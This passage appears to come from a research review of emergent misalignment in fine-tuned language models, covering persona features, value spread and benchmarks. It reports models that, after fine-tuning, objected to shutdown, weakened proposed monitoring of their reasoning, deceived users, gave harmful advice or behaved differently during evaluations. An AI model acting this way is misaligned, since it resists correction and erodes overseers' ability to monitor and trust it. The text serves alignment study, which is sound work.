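The objection is weaker when a model learns from its own answers, as it does in most reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with every prompt instructing it to do so. When the test included that exact instruction, the model gave misaligned replies to the standard questions 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. After training on its own answers, prompts with a similar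 or opposite instruction produced no misalignment. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped. The reduction MacDiarmid and colleagues found is therefore probably not due only to a mismatch between training and test prompts, but tests without the training prompt will tend to exaggerate it.

### Unpopular tastes

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also cause misalignment. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) observed that models misaligned by training on medical falsehoods, lies or reward hacking tended to prefer music, art and atmospheres that most people dislike. Woodruff then tested the reverse by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on open-ended questions about taste, each answered with an unpopular but harmless preference. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the insecure-code study.

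Fine-tuning on a control dataset that expressed popular preferences in the same contexts and just as forcefully caused notably less misalignment, so a new readiness to state opinions can't explain the whole effect. Woodruff found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and also when the answers were longer or expressed the preference more mildly.

The effect runs both ways between harmful conduct and unpopular taste. The overlap account predicts this because gradient overlap is symmetrical. The persona account does too, because if offensive characters tend to have unusual taste, unusual taste is some evidence of an offensive character. One commenter on Woodruff's note proposed a simpler possibility, that the model learns to give unpopular answers of every kind. Harmful advice is usually unpopular, so the standard questions can't distinguish this from malice. The commenter suggested testing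 models with opinions that are unpopular but ethically sound. A model that had only learned to give unpopular answers should endorse them, while a malicious one should not.

### Claims of consciousness

GPT-4.1 normally denies being conscious. In *Consciousness Cluster* (2026), researchers fine-tuned it on 600 short examples in which it said it was conscious and had feelings, while still identifying as an AI. They then tested 20 preferences that the examples had not mentioned.

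The largest changes concerned self-preservation, autonomy and privacy. The model's answers expressed objections to shutdown, to the deletion of its weights and to changes in its persona. They also expressed a desire for more independence, a dislike of having its written reasoning monitored and the view that it deserved moral consideration. Its answers about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, did not clearly change, and it did not clearly express a wish for a body.

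These changes sometimes affected what the model did. When a simulated colleague invited it to contribute to a proposal for monitoring the reasoning of AI systems, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring. But it did this openly, acted on its preferences only when invited to, and kept helping with tasks it said it disliked. It also expressed more empathy for people. On the questions from the insecure-code study, it spoke of wanting unlimited autonomy in only one of ten prompt settings. This pattern differs from the one that follows fine-tuning on insecure code.

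The controls included copies trained to say that they were not conscious and copies trained to say that they were a toaster. The model trained to say that it was conscious showed broad shifts in preferences compared with these controls, so training a model to make odd statements about itself was not enough to cause the shifts. Training models to claim consciousness had weaker effects on Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. Most of the tests measured what models said rather than what they did.

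Of the experiments in this group, this one looks most like a chain of associations. Fine-tuning links the model to consciousness, and human writing links consciousness to moral worth, and moral worth to a claim to survival and privacy. But the fine-tuning taught the model a fact about its own character, so it may instead have adopted the persona of a conscious AI, which is familiar from fiction and would already include the same preferences. Instructing the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious moved its preferences in generally the same directions, and much further. This set of preferences was therefore available before the fine-tuning, as we would expect if the model had adopted a persona, though the links in a chain could have been available too.

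### Training on values themselves

Developers usually try to instil good values, such as honesty and empathy, and these might spread too. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on each of 15 values separately. They took four public collections of preference pairs and used a language model to label the values in each response. For each value, they kept the pairs in which only one response expressed it and marked that response as the better one. They then trained the models on these pairs with DPO and examined the values in their replies to 6,360 prompts about political issues.

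Related values tended to appear together. Models trained on creativity often expressed innovation, those trained on justice expressed fairness, and those trained on honesty expressed respect and transparency. When the researchers tried to instil deception in post-trained models, the models most often expressed the contrasting values of transparency and accountability.

These results come from models that were also instructed to express the chosen value. In the three fully post-trained models, the value appeared in just under 3% of replies at first and in about 4% after training alone. It appeared in 16% to 54% with the instruction alone, and in 22% to 56% with both training and the instruction. Most of the apparent spread in these models could therefore come from following the instruction. In the models that had only been pretrained, the instruction alone had no useful effect, while training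 alone raised the rate from under 2% to between 5% and 11%.

Value labels also overlap, so a reply that praises creative solutions will usually count as innovative too, even if training changed only one value. And a list of the most common values after training doesn't show which values became more common. Transparency and accountability, for example, may have survived the attempt to instil deception rather than increased because of it, as Arora and colleagues suggest when they attribute the result to earlier safety training.

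Training and instructing models to express empathy, honesty or respect for the law made them refuse more harmful requests, while doing the same with violence or deception made them refuse fewer. Creativity reduced refusals even more than violence did, which a developer would not guess from the word. By contrast, all 15 values, including violence, made the models express more empathy and validate users more. Because this change followed from every value, it can't depend on the particular value. It probably comes from something the models shared, such as the source of the preference data, and so counts as unspecific disturbance.

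Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs*, trained models on whole sets of values instead of single ones. Each set was a profile of the importance a person attaches to the ten basic values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as power, security and benevolence. They trained a separate version of Llama-2 7B on each of 154 profiles, 140 from respondents to the European Social Survey and 14 artificial extremes. Each model learned to argue about social issues as a person with its profile would, and to predict how far it would agree with statements about values.

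On average, these models produced toxic text for 30.9% of provocative prompts, compared with 17.0% for the original model. Copies trained on general instructions or grammar correction had rates of about 5%. Toxic training text does not obviously explain the increase, since an automatic filter rated only five of the more than 8,000 training passages as potentially toxic.

The average alone doesn't show that values caused the harm, because training on arguments about controversial issues might make a model more combative whatever its value profile. Fine-tuning can also have odd effects without involving values. For example, copies trained to summarise conversations wrote more negative text about disfavoured groups than the value-trained models did. Differences between the profiles are better evidence, because all 154 models learned in the same way. Choi and colleagues found that particular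 values correlated with particular kinds of harmful behaviour, in line with psychological research on people. Telling the models to disregard the values associated with a risk also made them safer, even though the instruction didn't mention safety.

### Measuring eight behaviours separately

Most of these studies measure misalignment as a single rate, often from only eight questions. A language model scores each answer, and the researchers count those that fall below a fixed cut-off. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Vansh Gupta and colleagues (2026) in which changing the judge model or the cut-off substantially changed the rate for identical answers. A loss of ability can also be counted as misalignment, and the rate depends on the format of the answer.

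Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark called EMERGE to deal with these problems. It has 3,202 test items covering eight behaviours: abusive content, hostility to humans, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fine-tuning dataset, the researchers removed test items on the same subjects, so that more bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice would not count as spread. For each behaviour, they calculated:

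shift = (rate after fine-tuning − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model misbehaves every time. If a model deceived in 60% of cases before training and 77% afterwards, the shift would be 0.17 ÷ 0.40, or about 0.43.

The study tested eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. All but the insecure code dataset had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers. The first two columns of figures below are averages over the datasets. The last column shows the change in hallucination after training on made-up facts, measured on subjects outside the training data.

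| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Hallucination after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.995 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.974 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.831 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.479 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.672 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.930 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

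The average shift was 0.23 across all eight models and close to zero in the matched controls, which received benign training. The test prompts and fine-tuning in general therefore explain almost none of the apparent misalignment. Two judges from different model families scored every answer, and Domingues and colleagues calculated the shifts separately for each judge before averaging them, so the result doesn't depend on one judge's scale. The judges could still share a bias, and only one person checked their scores.

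Some of the misalignment may reflect damage to the models. Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shift, also scored almost 7 percentage points lower on tests of ability. The share of coherent answers fell in every model, by as much as 27 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, and the researchers could measure misbehaviour only in the answers that remained coherent. They also trained each model only once on each dataset, so reporting results to three decimal places overstates how precisely the differences between models are known.

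The two newest models showed little spread, possibly because the fine-tuning did not teach them the target behaviour. As the last column shows, they barely hallucinated more after training meant to make them hallucinate. That check used only 23 questions, but a similar check on sycophancy gave much the same result. Domingues and colleagues suspect that Qwen3.8-27B's unusual design made the training less effective, because their method left much of the network untouched.

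The benchmark also shows that models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehave in different ways. The persona account predicts that they would misbehave similarly, because it attributes emergent misalignment to a single malicious character. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the original eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, and the largest of these differences was usually in deception. Models fine-tuned on insecure code scored zero on the eight questions but still showed an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Wang and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in their earlier study, where insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice made them recommend harmful things directly.

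The persona account can explain these differences by allowing for several bad characters, but its proponents then need to specify in advance which dataset elicits which character. The profiles were more alike among the worst-affected models, which gave misaligned answers to almost half of the original questions. These models may have converged on one malicious character, or their high rates of misalignment may simply have limited how much their profiles could differ.

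## Measurements inside the model

A model that starts recommending fraud after training on bad medical advice may have taken on a bad character, or it may now respond to questions about money much as it responds to questions about medicine. Researchers often can't tell which from its answers alone, so they have looked for the cause in its activations.

### Finding and changing a direction

At each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called activations. In the model that Nadaf studied, the list has 5,120 entries. A direction is a pattern of change across the list. To find the direction for a trait, researchers usually average the activations over responses that show the trait, then subtract the average over responses that show its opposite. When the trait belongs to a character, the result is a persona vector. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human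 Feedback* (2025), researchers can extract a persona vector automatically from only a written description of the trait.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for cruel responses and (1, 1) for kind ones. The difference is (3, 0), and scaling it to a length of 1 gives the direction for cruelty, (1, 0). An activation of (2, 5) contains 2 units of cruelty. Adding 3 units, which researchers call steering, gives (5, 5). Removing the direction gives (0, 5).

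A sparse autoencoder finds directions in a model's activations without researchers having to choose a trait first. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild the activations from a large set of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then work out what each feature represents, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

A feature that becomes more active after harmful training may accompany the harm without causing it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful answers and compared them with copies trained on good answers. The features that differed most between the two versions mostly had no obvious connection with harm. For each model, the researchers chose about 30 features whose descriptions suggested bad conduct, then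 steered well-behaved models with each one. Only a fifth of these features caused misalignment, and the size of a feature's change during training did not predict how much harm it could cause.

Steering experiments also need a control, because a strong enough push in any direction can disturb a model. Vetter and colleagues also steered with features drawn at random from those that had changed. In three of the models, the random features produced coherent misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2% to 5% for the chosen features.

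### Features for bad characters

Wang and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. They ranked the features by how much their activity rose after training on wrong answers, tested the top 1,000 by steering with them, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest feature is most active on pretraining text that quotes morally dubious characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

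These results fit the persona account, in which fine-tuning strengthens a character that the model learned in pretraining. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for wrong answers, some of the models' written reasoning included mentions of a "bad boy" persona.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in all four of their models. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activates on requests for an uncensored or evil assistant. Steering with it raised the rate of misaligned answers to 62%, while fine-tuning reached at most 35%. But steering can push a feature harder than training would, so this result shows that the feature can cause misaligned answers without measuring how much it contributed during fine-tuning.

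Runjin Chen and colleagues used persona vectors to reach a similar conclusion in 2025. According to Li and colleagues, Chen's team compared a model's activations when it was told to be evil with those when it was told to be kind, and found that narrow fine-tuning caused broad shifts in persona.

Nadaf tested whether misalignment can develop without such directions. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct processed the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected who was supposed to be speaking. Nadaf used these differences to extract a small set of persona directions before any harmful fine-tuning, then changed the activations as follows.

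| Training | Change to the activations | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | None | 27.7% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Persona directions removed throughout | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Random directions removed throughout | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning | Persona directions added | Up to 45.4% |

This is the best causal evidence for the persona account, but it has a serious weakness. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data. The intervention may have prevented the model from acting as any kind of bad adviser, in which case it learned no narrow behavior that could spread. The random directions may also have accounted for much less of the model's ordinary activity, which would make removing them a weak control.

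When Nadaf removed the persona directions only after fine-tuning, misalignment fell by about a third. Either the trained model had other ways to express it, or removal works less well at that stage. Nadaf also cites Drake and Eberstadt, who confirmed that removing a persona direction during training reduces misalignment in models of two other sizes. But in one of their experiments, pushing the model away from the direction raised misalignment from 24% to 51%, perhaps because training compensated for the push.

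### What kind of text activates the character

If persona features come from pretraining, text about villains might be enough to strengthen them. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villainous characters, domination and manipulation. Fine-tuning on these documents made models incoherent but rarely misaligned, even when the researchers turned the documents into answers to matching prompts.

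Vetter and colleagues then had GPT-4o mini write new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers up to 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% for pairs inspired by random documents. So the subject matter contributed, but only when it appeared in a suitable form. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant instead of creating a new one.

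They could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing mattered more. An experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the phrasing is less essential. Fine-tuning on chemistry answers that people had written for a question-and-answer website caused broad misalignment. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment than the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted ones caused some, so part of the effect seems to be a general disturbance from fine-tuning rather than a result of bad answers.

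### One direction for many kinds of harm

If different kinds of bad training bring out the same character, they should shift a model's activations in similar directions. Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models misaligned by different datasets and found similarities mostly above 0.8. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a similarity close to 0. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports similar agreement in the changes to the models' weights.

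In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo and colleagues found that the general solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. A shared direction could also explain this. If one direction already makes bad advice more likely on every subject, training can simply strengthen it. To give bad advice only about money, the model must also learn when not to use that direction, and data that contain only financial questions don't train it to do that.

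Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning a model on risky financial advice with different learning schedules, which set how training step size changes over time. No schedule produced a model that learned the advice as well as another but was much less harmful elsewhere. The largest such difference in harmfulness, measured on 320 test questions, was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. The experiment varied only the schedule, so a narrow solution may still exist.

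### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.73 between harm and distance from the training data, which is the main evidence for the overlap account. They started with 2,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and kept the 822 that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. They recorded each original model's activations at the end of every test prompt and every training prompt. They defined a test prompt's distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average activations of the training prompts.

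They then fine-tuned the models on insecure code or bad advice, and a judge model scored each answer's harmfulness from 0 to 100. Before fine-tuning, the average correlation between distance and harm was only −0.07, so the closest prompts had not already been getting much more harmful answers.

The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts any single answer. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, divided them into groups of up to 20 and compared the group averages, which hides much of the variation between prompts. They also reported the layer with the best result for each model, although many other layers showed the same pattern. In the advice datasets, the closest prompts tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Open-endedness can't explain the results for insecure code, where the closest prompts did not tend to be more open-ended.

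Distance also failed to predict the effects of small changes in wording. Adding random tokens to the end of a question could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but for these additions and for paraphrases, the correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07. A direction that Li and colleagues had fitted to the harm scores of the 822 prompts did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75. The original model's activations can therefore help predict where harm will appear, but a single distance captures only part of the relevant information.

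Zhang and colleagues found further support for the overlap account in how fine-tuning changes activations. For each prompt, they subtracted the activations before fine-tuning from those after. Using only the patterns of change in the training prompts, they could reconstruct the changes in test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. Test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed more like them. This overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in reconstruction accuracy in a middle layer, but only 26% in the final layer. Overlap with random directions accounted for 3% in the middle layer. These results show that changes spread between similar prompts, but they do not show that the changes concern values, because there was no comparison with models fine-tuned on similar but harmless data.

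*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, proposes that the harm arises from superposition, the overlapping way a model stores its features. When training strengthens one feature, it also strengthens nearby features, including harmful ones, in proportion to their similarity. If one of these nearby features is a toxic persona feature, the overlap and persona accounts can both be right. Overlap would explain how training strengthened that feature, and the persona would explain why so many kinds of behaviour then changed.

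### Where the shared direction fails

The format of the training data also matters, even when the content stays the same. Li and colleagues rewrote an answer expressing a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos as a small program that returns the same words. They converted bad medical advice in a similar way, and turned insecure code into ordinary advice. Models trained on the code versions gave about half as many misaligned answers. This could be because the test questions were ordinary conversation, which the code versions resembled less. The persona account can also explain the drop, because a program that returns an opinion is weaker evidence that the Assistant holds it.

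Because format had an effect, Li and colleagues checked the shared direction on a wider range of datasets. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers.

| Model | Training data compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
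| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

A causal test confirmed the difference. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.30%, but removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. A developer who relied on one universal direction could therefore make a model more misaligned. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also found nearly unrelated misalignment directions in different domains, in a setting where the training data were well aligned.

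These results rule out the simplest persona account, in which every harmful dataset activates the same evil character through the same internal mechanism. Supporters of the persona account can again propose several bad characters instead of one. Wang and colleagues had already found that each dataset activated its own mix of features, with insecure code the most distinctive. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice tended to activate a feature for understatement. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, the three strongest features produced megalomania, rigid views about gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

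They can also question whether the directions are comparable. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait depends on which persona the model is enacting. Two misaligned models might therefore represent harm differently because they are enacting different personas. Differences in format could also have affected the extracted directions. When Nadaf kept the words the same and changed only the description of the speaker, the persona directions for four subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would. This shows that the original model had similar persona directions across subjects, but not that training on insecure code used them.

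### A signal of being on the right track

The chain account requires value to pass between particular things, such as a festival and its sponsor, but most of these studies measured harmful behaviour in general. Value might pass between such things through a general value signal inside the model. In second-order conditioning, a cue seems to become linked to the motivational state that the bridge item arouses, so a similar link would be worth looking for in language models.

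Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They then compared Qwen3-8B's activations just before and just after the player satisfied the rule in the next paragraph after discovering it. The value axis is the average difference between these activations.

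Outside the game, on mathematics problems, activations pointed further along the axis when the model said its answer was correct, and less far when it was about to change its approach. Steering towards high value reduced backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it.

Jiang and colleagues then used direct preference optimization to train 50 copies of the model, each to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. The target word had the highest value on the axis in 21% of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2% afterwards. The training did not use the axis, so learning a preference had changed a more general signal. In most trials, however, another word still scored higher.

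The preference also affected an unrelated task, apparently by making the model more confident in its code. When Jiang and colleagues told the copies to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the copies wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the model did when steered towards high value. Control words had no such effect, and words that other copies had learned to avoid had the opposite effect.

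Jiang and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in its own course, not how desirable a word is. The preferred word's value rose when the model itself wrote the word, but did not rise in the same way when the word appeared in the user's prompt. Steering an option in the prompt towards high value also didn't make the model choose it more often. Fine-tuning on the answers to one set of problems raised the value of new answers of the same kind, but not of answers to a different set, so the training did not make the model more confident about everything.

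One of their results looks more like value passing through a link. They examined the model that Hua and colleagues had trained to add type hints only during evaluations. Its invented training documents also described Wood Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems. After this training, prompts that mentioned Wood Labs scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the value axis than prompts about ordinary use. The original model showed almost no difference. The model may have connected the company with evaluation and evaluation with reward, or evaluations may have clearer standards of success. A copy trained on documents that described Wood Labs as an ordinary customer would help show whether the link mattered.

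### Moral value in judgements of grammar and price

Some models also mix up different kinds of value without special training. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) wrote 68 sentences about actions that ranged from very good to very bad, with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but the correlation was 0.58 for GPT-3.5 and 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about funding clean water with retirement savings.

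A second set of sentences placed an object, such as a watch, in the background of a good or bad action. When Qwen saw only the objects, its estimates of what they were worth correlated at 0.78 with real prices. When it saw them within the sentences, that correlation fell to 0.24, and its estimates correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the action.

Cho and colleagues found a direction for moral value by subtracting the activations for bad actions from those for good ones. Removing or reversing this direction in Qwen's middle layers improved the model's grammar ratings. Reversing it also raised the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. Moral value was therefore interfering with the grammar and price judgements, not just correlated with them. By contrast, grammar and price had little effect on the models' moral ratings.

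The activations showed the same mixing before instruction tuning, so pretraining alone can produce it. The ratings of some newer models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, showed little or no sign of it. Cho and colleagues suggest that such overlap might contribute to emergent misalignment, because a change to one kind of value would also alter others. They did not fine-tune any models to test this. A simple test would be to train a model to approve of harmful acts and check whether it then rates sentences describing them as more grammatical.

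A shared value signal could not by itself make a change affect Veldan rather than its rival. If a prompt mentioned the disparaged festival, a lower signal might make the model judge any firm in that prompt more harshly. If the prompt named only Veldan, the model would first have to connect the firm with the festival, and the signal could then affect its judgment of the firm. None of these studies tracked a bridge item inside a model while a value spread, so it is still unknown whether models use this route.

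## Forecasting which values will change

If some measurement taken before training showed which values would change, a developer could guard against unwanted changes without knowing how values spread. Forecasts also help compare the accounts of that spread, because different accounts suggest different predictors. If overlap causes the spread, two values that look similar inside the model should change together, whereas if chains cause it, the strength of the links between the two values should matter more.

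### Training on one value and testing the rest

Liu and colleagues tested similarity as a predictor by fine-tuning 460 models, each on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The values included giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and respecting a user's chosen approach. They started from four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, which had been through pretraining only. For 49 of the values, they trained one copy of each base model on preference pairs and another on 5,000 generated examples. Public data contained too few preference pairs for the other 17 values, so they trained copies for those only on generated examples and left them out of the comparison of predictors.

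The copies trained on preference pairs first had to learn to follow instructions. Ordinary instruction data might have changed their values, so the researchers removed every example that touched on any of the 66 values and used the remaining 19,748.

They tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflict. In one scenario, a gardener who has read conflicting advice demands a plain yes or no about pruning roses before a frost. Another language model scored how well each reply served the values at stake. A model's alignment with a value, which ranges from 0 to 1, is its average score across all the scenarios that involve that value.

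If a is the alignment before training and a′ is the alignment afterwards, the generalization score G is:

G = (a′ − a) ÷ (1 − a) if alignment rises or stays the same

G = (a′ − a) ÷ a if alignment falls

Suppose training on honest feedback raises a model's alignment with avoiding a preachy tone from 0.40 to 0.55. The score is 0.15 ÷ 0.60 = 0.25, so the training closed a quarter of the gap to perfect alignment. If alignment had fallen to 0.30 instead, the score would be −0.10 ÷ 0.40 = −0.25. Calculating the score for each pairing of the 49 values trained in both ways with the 66 tested values gives a 49-by-66 matrix.

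In the matrix for Qwen3-8B after preference training, the average score for the trained value was 0.33. The other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18, so a typical side effect was more than half as large as the intended effect. The lowest score was −0.79, equivalent to a fall from 0.40 to about 0.08. Liu and colleagues show the individual scores only as colours in heatmaps and do not name the strongest positive or negative pairs.

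Two values conflict in every scenario, so a model that gives more weight to one usually serves the other less well. A negative score means that a value has lost priority, but the model might still act on that value when it doesn't conflict with another.

Some of the positive scores may come from direct training rather than side effects. Each preference pair went into the dataset for only one value, but the better response in a pair could serve several values. If the more honest responses were also less preachy, the training taught both values directly.

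### Similarity as a predictor

To forecast the scores, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a list of numbers and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of lists. They built the lists in five ways. The simplest used only the written description of a value, and another used the text of responses that supported or opposed it. The other three used the model's internals: its persona vector for the value, the direction in which training on the value would push its activations, and the difference in weights between copies of the model trained for and against the value.

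Similarity between descriptions was almost useless, with a rank correlation of 0.05 with the real effects. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. If the scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.45 would let a developer judge correctly for about 65% of pairs whether an effect was above or below the middle of the range, compared with 52% using descriptions and 50% by guessing. (Li and colleagues' correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm looks stronger, but it compares averages over groups of questions.)

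No similarity measure could have predicted the scores perfectly, because A is as similar to B as B is to A, but training on A can change B more than training on B changes A. To find the highest correlation such a measure could reach, Liu and colleagues averaged the scores for the two directions and correlated the averages with the original scores, which gave 0.89.

That figure overstates the symmetry of the effects, because each average includes the score it is compared with. Even if the two directions were uncorrelated, the figure would be about 0.71. The reported 0.89 implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the effect of A on B and the effect of B on A. Gradient overlap predicts equal effects for equal training steps, so moderate symmetry is compatible with it, particularly as the datasets for different values were not equally effective.

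Activations help predict which values will change, which favours the overlap account over any theory in which values spread because people would describe them similarly. But most of the variation remains unexplained, and building the persona vectors from the actual training pairs improved the forecasts only slightly.

None of these analyses tests whether training on one value changes another through a third, because every predictor compares the trained value directly with the tested one. A first check would be to search the matrix for cases where training on A raises B, training on B raises C, and training on A raises C by more than the similarity of A and C would suggest. Such cases would be only weak evidence that the change reached C through B, since all three values might share something that the similarity measure misses.

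### Another model's results as a predictor

The effects measured in one model predicted those in another far better than similarity did. When both models had the same kind of training, their matrices correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, even between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo. The correlation was only 0.58 to 0.69 when one matrix came from preference training and the other from supervised fine-tuning. A developer could therefore measure side effects in a small model and expect many of the same ones in a larger model, provided both are trained with the same method and data.

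A smaller pilot on Andy Liu's website, *may research note* (2026), found weaker agreement. It covered nine prohibitions, such as not telling white lies and not using stereotypes. Persona vectors predicted the effects with a correlation of about 0.32, compared with about 0.63 for results from another model. Even repeating the experiment on the same model with a different split of the data gave a correlation of only about 0.8. The pilot covered just 72 pairs of values, so its estimates are much less certain than the larger study's.

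Agreement between models does not show that they connect values in the same way, because some values may rise after almost any training. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, for example, training on any of the 15 values made models more validating. A shared rise like this would make two matrices look alike even if the choice of trained value hardly mattered. The average drift that Hunter and colleagues measured is an obvious baseline, but Liu and colleagues do not report how well it would predict their matrices.

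Researchers found two other uses for persona vectors. In one, they trained Qwen3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated the set into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to its trained values. Models resisted better when the persona vectors for their trained values were more similar, with a correlation of 0.43. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12 with resistance, which could be chance.

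In the other, they sorted 266 values from real conversations with Claude into four groups: emotional support, careful reasoning, protection of society, and professional and intellectual integrity. Training a model on values from the same group tended to have similar effects, more so than with the groups in two existing classifications based on descriptions or theories of human values.

Theories of human values might still offer some guidance. Schwartz's theory arranges its ten values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) used example-based prompts to shift particular values in four models, and also fine-tuned one of them. Conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on the circle, were often among the values that moved most closely with others. Chen and Shen measured these movements but did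 not try to forecast them. These three values may move together simply because the same action often supports all of them.

### How far a behaviour travels

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how much a behaviour learned in one subject appears in another. They trained five models to give unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports and tested them on other subjects, such as cooking and DIY repairs. They also trained models to agree with users' mistaken beliefs about law or medicine, a form of sycophancy.

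The researchers varied the learning rate, the amount of data, the length of training and other settings, so that some copies learned the behaviour much more thoroughly than others. For each pair of subjects, they then compared how often the copies showed the behaviour in the trained subject and in the untrained one.

The points fall close to a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. The relationship is:

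z(untrained subject) = α + β × z(trained subject)

Here z is the transformed rate, α sets the height of the line and β is its slope. A steeper line means the behaviour increases faster in the untrained subject as the model learns it in the trained one.

For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to DIY, the slope β was 0.63 when the researchers trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. As an illustration, suppose the original model gives unsafe advice 2% of the time on both subjects, which makes α equal to −0.76 for the first layers and −1.29 for the last. If training raises the medical rate to 90%, its transformed value is 1.28. For the first layers, the transformed DIY value is then −0.76 + 0.63 × 1.28 = 0.05, or a rate of about 52%.

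| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe DIY advice, first three layers trained | Unsafe DIY advice, last three layers trained |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10% | 6% | 4% |
| 50% | 22% | 10% |
| 90% | 52% | 21% |

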